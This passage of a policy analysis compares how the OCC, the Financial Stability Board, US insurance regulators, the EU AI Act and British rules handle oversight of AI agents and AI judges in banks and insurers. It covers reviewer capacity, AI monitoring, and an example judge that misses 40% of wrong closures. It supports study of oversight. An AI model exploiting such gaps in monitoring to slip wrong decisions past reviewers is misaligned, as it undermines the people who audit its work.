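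However, it can't detect a wrong decision that the agent was allowed to make. For example, an agent that accepts forged invoices is still acting within its purpose. A bank that reported only out-of-scope actions could therefore have none to report despite thousands of wrong closures.

### The OCC's test for human review

A reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or stop what the AI system is doing. Just clicking a button to approve may not count, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. The OCC applies this to humans both in the loop and on the loop.

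Two of the four requirements address problems described earlier: Cigna's doctors reportedly lacked information, and Bank of America's compliance staff lacked authority.

Capacity is the easiest to check, because an examiner can calculate the time available for each review from the staffing plan and the number of alerts, without access to the AI system. If ten analysts each work 150 hours a month and together have to confirm 100,000 closures in that month, they have an average of 54 seconds for each. As with the review times at Cigna, the figure is conclusive only when it is very low.

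The OCC's test is whether a reviewer could catch an error. A bank could meet it by showing that its reviewers are qualified and have a reasonable workload, but it would need to plant mistakes, or run some similar test, to show that they do catch errors. The Financial Stability Board went a little further in its June draft, suggesting that firms investigate reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations and those who overrule the agent so often that it may be pursuing the wrong goal.

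### What counts as assurance

The assurance pillar covers the evidence that the other controls keep working. It includes attempts to attack the system or provoke bad behaviour, testing with AI judges, challenge by independent people, audits, documentation and checks on suppliers. Uses that are consequential, autonomous or fast-changing may need more frequent audits. The pillar also reflects the OCC's view that validating a system only once may not be enough if the system keeps changing.

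The framework therefore includes AI judges as a way to test other systems. The law firms' detailed accounts of it contain nothing about how accurate a judge should be, or whether a bank should test the judge before relying on it. A bank could list "AI judge reviews all closures" as evidence of assurance, although the judge in the worked example missed 40% of the incorrect closures. An examiner who knew this could ask for the judge's results on labelled cases, and the reference to independent challenge would support that request.

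The resilience pillar is more specific about what should happen after a fault is discovered. After what the OCC calls a "misfire", a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that this work is complete. These steps would have helped in the insurance cases, where each appeal corrected only one denial.

### What happens to a bank that ignores the framework

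The OCC says that the framework creates no new requirements or expectations, and that banks aren't expected to use it to assess themselves. Departing from the framework doesn't by itself justify a "matter requiring attention", the formal finding examiners use to make a bank fix a problem.

OCC and FDIC rules that took effect on 2 November, two days before the framework appeared, also made such findings harder to issue. Under these rules, an examiner needs an actual violation of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that creates a material financial risk. According to Crowell & Moring, the chance that a bank will break the law later is not enough on its own.

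Suppose an examiner finds that the hypothetical bank has never tested its AI judge. On the earlier figures, the judge wrongly passes about 350 closures a month that should have led to a suspicious activity report, and failing to file those reports could well be a violation. But neither the bank nor the examiner knows this, because nobody has sampled the closures that the judge passed. The examiner could argue that the missing test breaks the Bank Secrecy Act's requirement for independent testing, but the bank could reply that auditors test its programme, though not the judge.

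The framework will still influence banks because it previews what examiners may ask. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the law firm Ballard Spahr, advises banks to check whether their programmes already cover the same points. Existing law applies to AI regardless of the framework, so a bank that sends an applicant a false reason for a refusal can't defend itself by blaming the model.

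### The Financial Stability Board's change of direction

The Financial Stability Board cannot bind banks or insurers, and its June draft describes its 12 practices as a "menu". In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden nevertheless expects the practices to influence supervisors, because they bring together what several major regulators already want.

The draft advised firms with many agents to adapt their human-resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The idea has some appeal because an agent should have the equivalent of an employee's manager, job description, limited access to systems and performance record. But an agent may simply follow an instruction that an employee would find absurd and usually ask about.

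In the final version, published on 15 October, the Board dropped the phrase. It instead said firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, as CNA reported. The Board also told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, and said more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. How much oversight a use needs depends on its importance and risk, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

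The Board attributed the stronger wording partly to comments on the draft. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) shows that the respondents included the American Bankers Association and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, so the consultation did not prevent firmer advice on agents.

Telling an agent to ask for approval when it is unsure works only if the agent can detect when it is wrong. Ordinary software can enforce a fixed condition, such as requiring approval before the agent closes any alert with a transfer abroad above $10,000, whether or not the agent detects a problem. Fixed conditions miss cases that nobody foresaw, so a firm would want to use both kinds of trigger and review a random sample of the cases that triggered neither.

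The June draft also accepted that AI will do much of the monitoring. It described an "AI-in-the-loop" arrangement, in which AI tracks performance and alerts the people who stay in control, and said this may become necessary as the number of AI systems grows. It also said that monitoring may sometimes have to be continuous or left to AI, with firms and individuals still accountable.

The draft's advice on benchmarking, or comparing a system's output with another system's, comes closest to addressing correlated errors. The Board wrote that benchmarking is most helpful when the other system provides a different perspective, for instance by using different data or methods. This is also good advice for choosing an AI judge, although the Board was writing about testing AI performance in general.

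Under the draft, firms also set their own pass marks, and should preferably do so before they see the results. Bank of America failed to set its pass marks in advance for most of the period. The Board admitted that setting them is harder for AI agents, because assessing agents is still "a live area of research".

### What American insurance regulators ask

American states regulate insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Its model bulletin of December 2023 is a template that each state can issue to its own insurers, and about half of the states have done so. The bulletin states that existing laws on unfair trade practices and claims handling apply to decisions made with AI. It also tells insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems, covering risk management, internal audit and suppliers.

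Controls should depend on the kind of decision, the possible harm to consumers, how much people are involved in the final decision, and how well the insurer can explain the outcome. The bulletin mentions testing for errors and bias but sets no limit for either. An insurer could comply by having a well-written programme, even if independent doctors never decide a sample of its denied claims afresh.

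The NAIC's newer evaluation tool gives examiners a set of questions to send to insurers. Its four parts cover how much AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, the details of high-risk systems, and the data that goes into them. Twelve states began testing the tool in 2026. Insurers' trade groups have raised concerns about the burden, overlap with existing examinations, and the confidentiality of the information insurers submit.

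Their complaint about overlap is reasonable if the tool only collects more descriptions of governance. It would be weaker if regulators used the tool to ask for a few numbers that nobody has now, such as the error rate in a random sample of denials that patients did not appeal. A regulator would learn more from one such figure than from a long account of committees and policies. The tool can't reach every case, because state insurance regulators have little authority over how Medicare Advantage plans decide coverage, which is the subject of the UnitedHealth lawsuit. State laws that require a clinician's review, such as California's, are more specific than the bulletin but have the same limit.

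### The EU's binding duties

The European Union's AI Act, unlike the American texts, is enforceable. It treats AI systems as high-risk if they assess a person's creditworthiness, or if they assess risk and set prices for people buying life or health insurance. Breaching the duties for these systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states backed a postponement to 2 December 2027.

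Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must automatically record events throughout its life, so that people can trace how it worked and identify risks. The firm that uses it must keep the logs for at least six months, and banks and insurers must keep them as part of the documentation that financial-services law requires. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. It doesn't specify whether a credit model's log must include search terms, failed lookups or the exact text the model received.

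The system's design must also let people oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The firm must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These conditions are very similar to the OCC's test for human review, but they are legal requirements in Europe.

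The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and makes the developer state in the instructions what that level is and which metrics were used. A lender would therefore learn what accuracy the developer claims for its credit model, but an applicant wouldn't. For credit and insurance, the developer assesses whether the system complies, with no outside body involved, though market authorities can investigate afterwards.

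The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out banks' decisions on money-laundering alerts, and it exempts fraud detection from the credit category. In private health insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing but not the denial of claims. Under these categories, a European version of Earnest's credit model would be high-risk, but the café's agent and Cigna's PxDx would not.

### Britain: a named manager

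British regulators rely more on holding individuals responsible. Under the senior managers regime, a bank has to assign its main activities to named executives, whom regulators can fine or ban if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The Bank of England's principles for model risk have applied since 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. They call for independent validation and for a senior manager to be responsible for model risk as a whole. Their definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it can cover systems that the American guidance leaves out.

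Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested in May that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). The evidence on hurried reviewers partly supports this view.

To punish an executive, a regulator has to show what reasonable steps would have been, which is hard when no regulatory text sets an acceptable error rate or a minimum test. An executive who relied on an AI judge with a 97% pass rate could argue that this was reasonable, since executives at many other banks might do the same. Accountability works better with an agreed way to measure whether the checks work.

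### How accurate a checker must be, and who checks it

The six main texts differ in legal force, but they are alike in leaving the level of accuracy to the firm.

| Text | Binding on firms? | Minimum accuracy for an AI checker | Who tests the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 model-risk guidance | No | None; generative AI is outside its scope | Not covered |
| OCC framework | No | None | Independent challenge and audit, as the risk warrants |
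| Financial Stability Board practices | No | None; firms set thresholds | The firm, preferably with staff who didn't build the system |
| NAIC model bulletin | Restates binding law | None | The insurer, with questions from state examiners |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for listed uses | "Appropriate" for the high-risk system; no separate rule for a checker | The developer, then market authorities |
| Bank of England principles | Supervisory expectations | None | Independent validators and internal audit |

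A good reason not to set a minimum catch rate for the checker alone is that the number of missed errors also depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose a rule required every AI judge to catch at least 80% of wrong decisions. At one bank, the agent is wrong in 1% of cases and the judge catches 60% of the errors, so 0.4% of decisions are wrong and undetected. At another, the agent is wrong in 10% of cases and the judge catches 80% of the errors, which leaves 2%. Only the second bank would pass, although it lets through five times as many errors per decision.

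A limit on the errors that remain after all the checks would avoid this problem. It would also let each firm decide whether to improve the agent, the judge or the human review. But the measured error rate would depend on who labels the cases. If one bank's investigators call a closure wrong only when a crime is obvious, and another's do so whenever a question went unasked, the two banks' error rates aren't comparable.

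A supervisor could reduce this difference by sending the same 200 files to the investigators at every bank. If one team marks 10 of them as wrong and another marks 30, the supervisor can allow for how strict each team is when comparing their reports. Examiners could also re-read some of each bank's labelled files, since a bank that has to stay below a limit has a reason to label leniently.

### Guidance or enforceable standards

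Supporters of flexible guidance point out that the technology changes faster than rules can. The EU has had to postpone its duties for high-risk systems, while the OCC calls its framework a "living document" and can revise it at any time. A requirement that suits a large bank may also be wasteful at a small one. The monthly reviews in the worked example need 22 people, which is reasonable for 100,000 closures but excessive for 500. And firms tend to treat a fixed requirement as a target and do no more than it demands.

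Another argument against a separate rule for AI judges is that banks already face penalties when they break the law, with or without AI. A firm that closes the wrong alerts can be fined for unfiled reports, as Bank of America was. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes the related point that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI even though the guidance leaves it out.

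Penalties come late and depend on somebody finding the errors. Softer guidance about testing would have changed little at Bank of America, which had already done the tests but had no limit fixed in advance and no obligation to act when a result exceeded it. The OCC's 2024 order imposed such duties on that bank alone, after the failure.

The case for detailed binding rules is weaker. Nobody knows what error rate is achievable for money-laundering alerts, so any number chosen now would be a guess. The EU's experience suggests that binding law also resorts to words like "appropriate" on accuracy. Rules about who must sign are easier to write, but Cigna's doctors did sign, and that didn't ensure careful review.

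A narrower rule would probably do more good than either. It would require large firms to have people re-decide a random sample of the cases their AI systems passed, using the original records. Each firm would at first choose its own tolerance, but would have to set it before seeing the results and report both to the supervisor. After a few years, supervisors would have comparable figures from many firms and could use them to set limits. The cost would be modest for a large bank. In the worked example, reading 500 passed closures twice each costs about $50,000 a month, or 1% of the cost of having people read every closure.

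Firms would object that such reports could be used against them in court, and the SEC's use of Merrill's own sampling shows that the objection is serious. Supervisors could respond by promising lighter penalties for errors that a firm finds, reports and corrects within a set time, and full penalties for errors it finds but doesn't correct. Without such a promise, firms that test honestly would create more evidence against themselves than firms that test less honestly.
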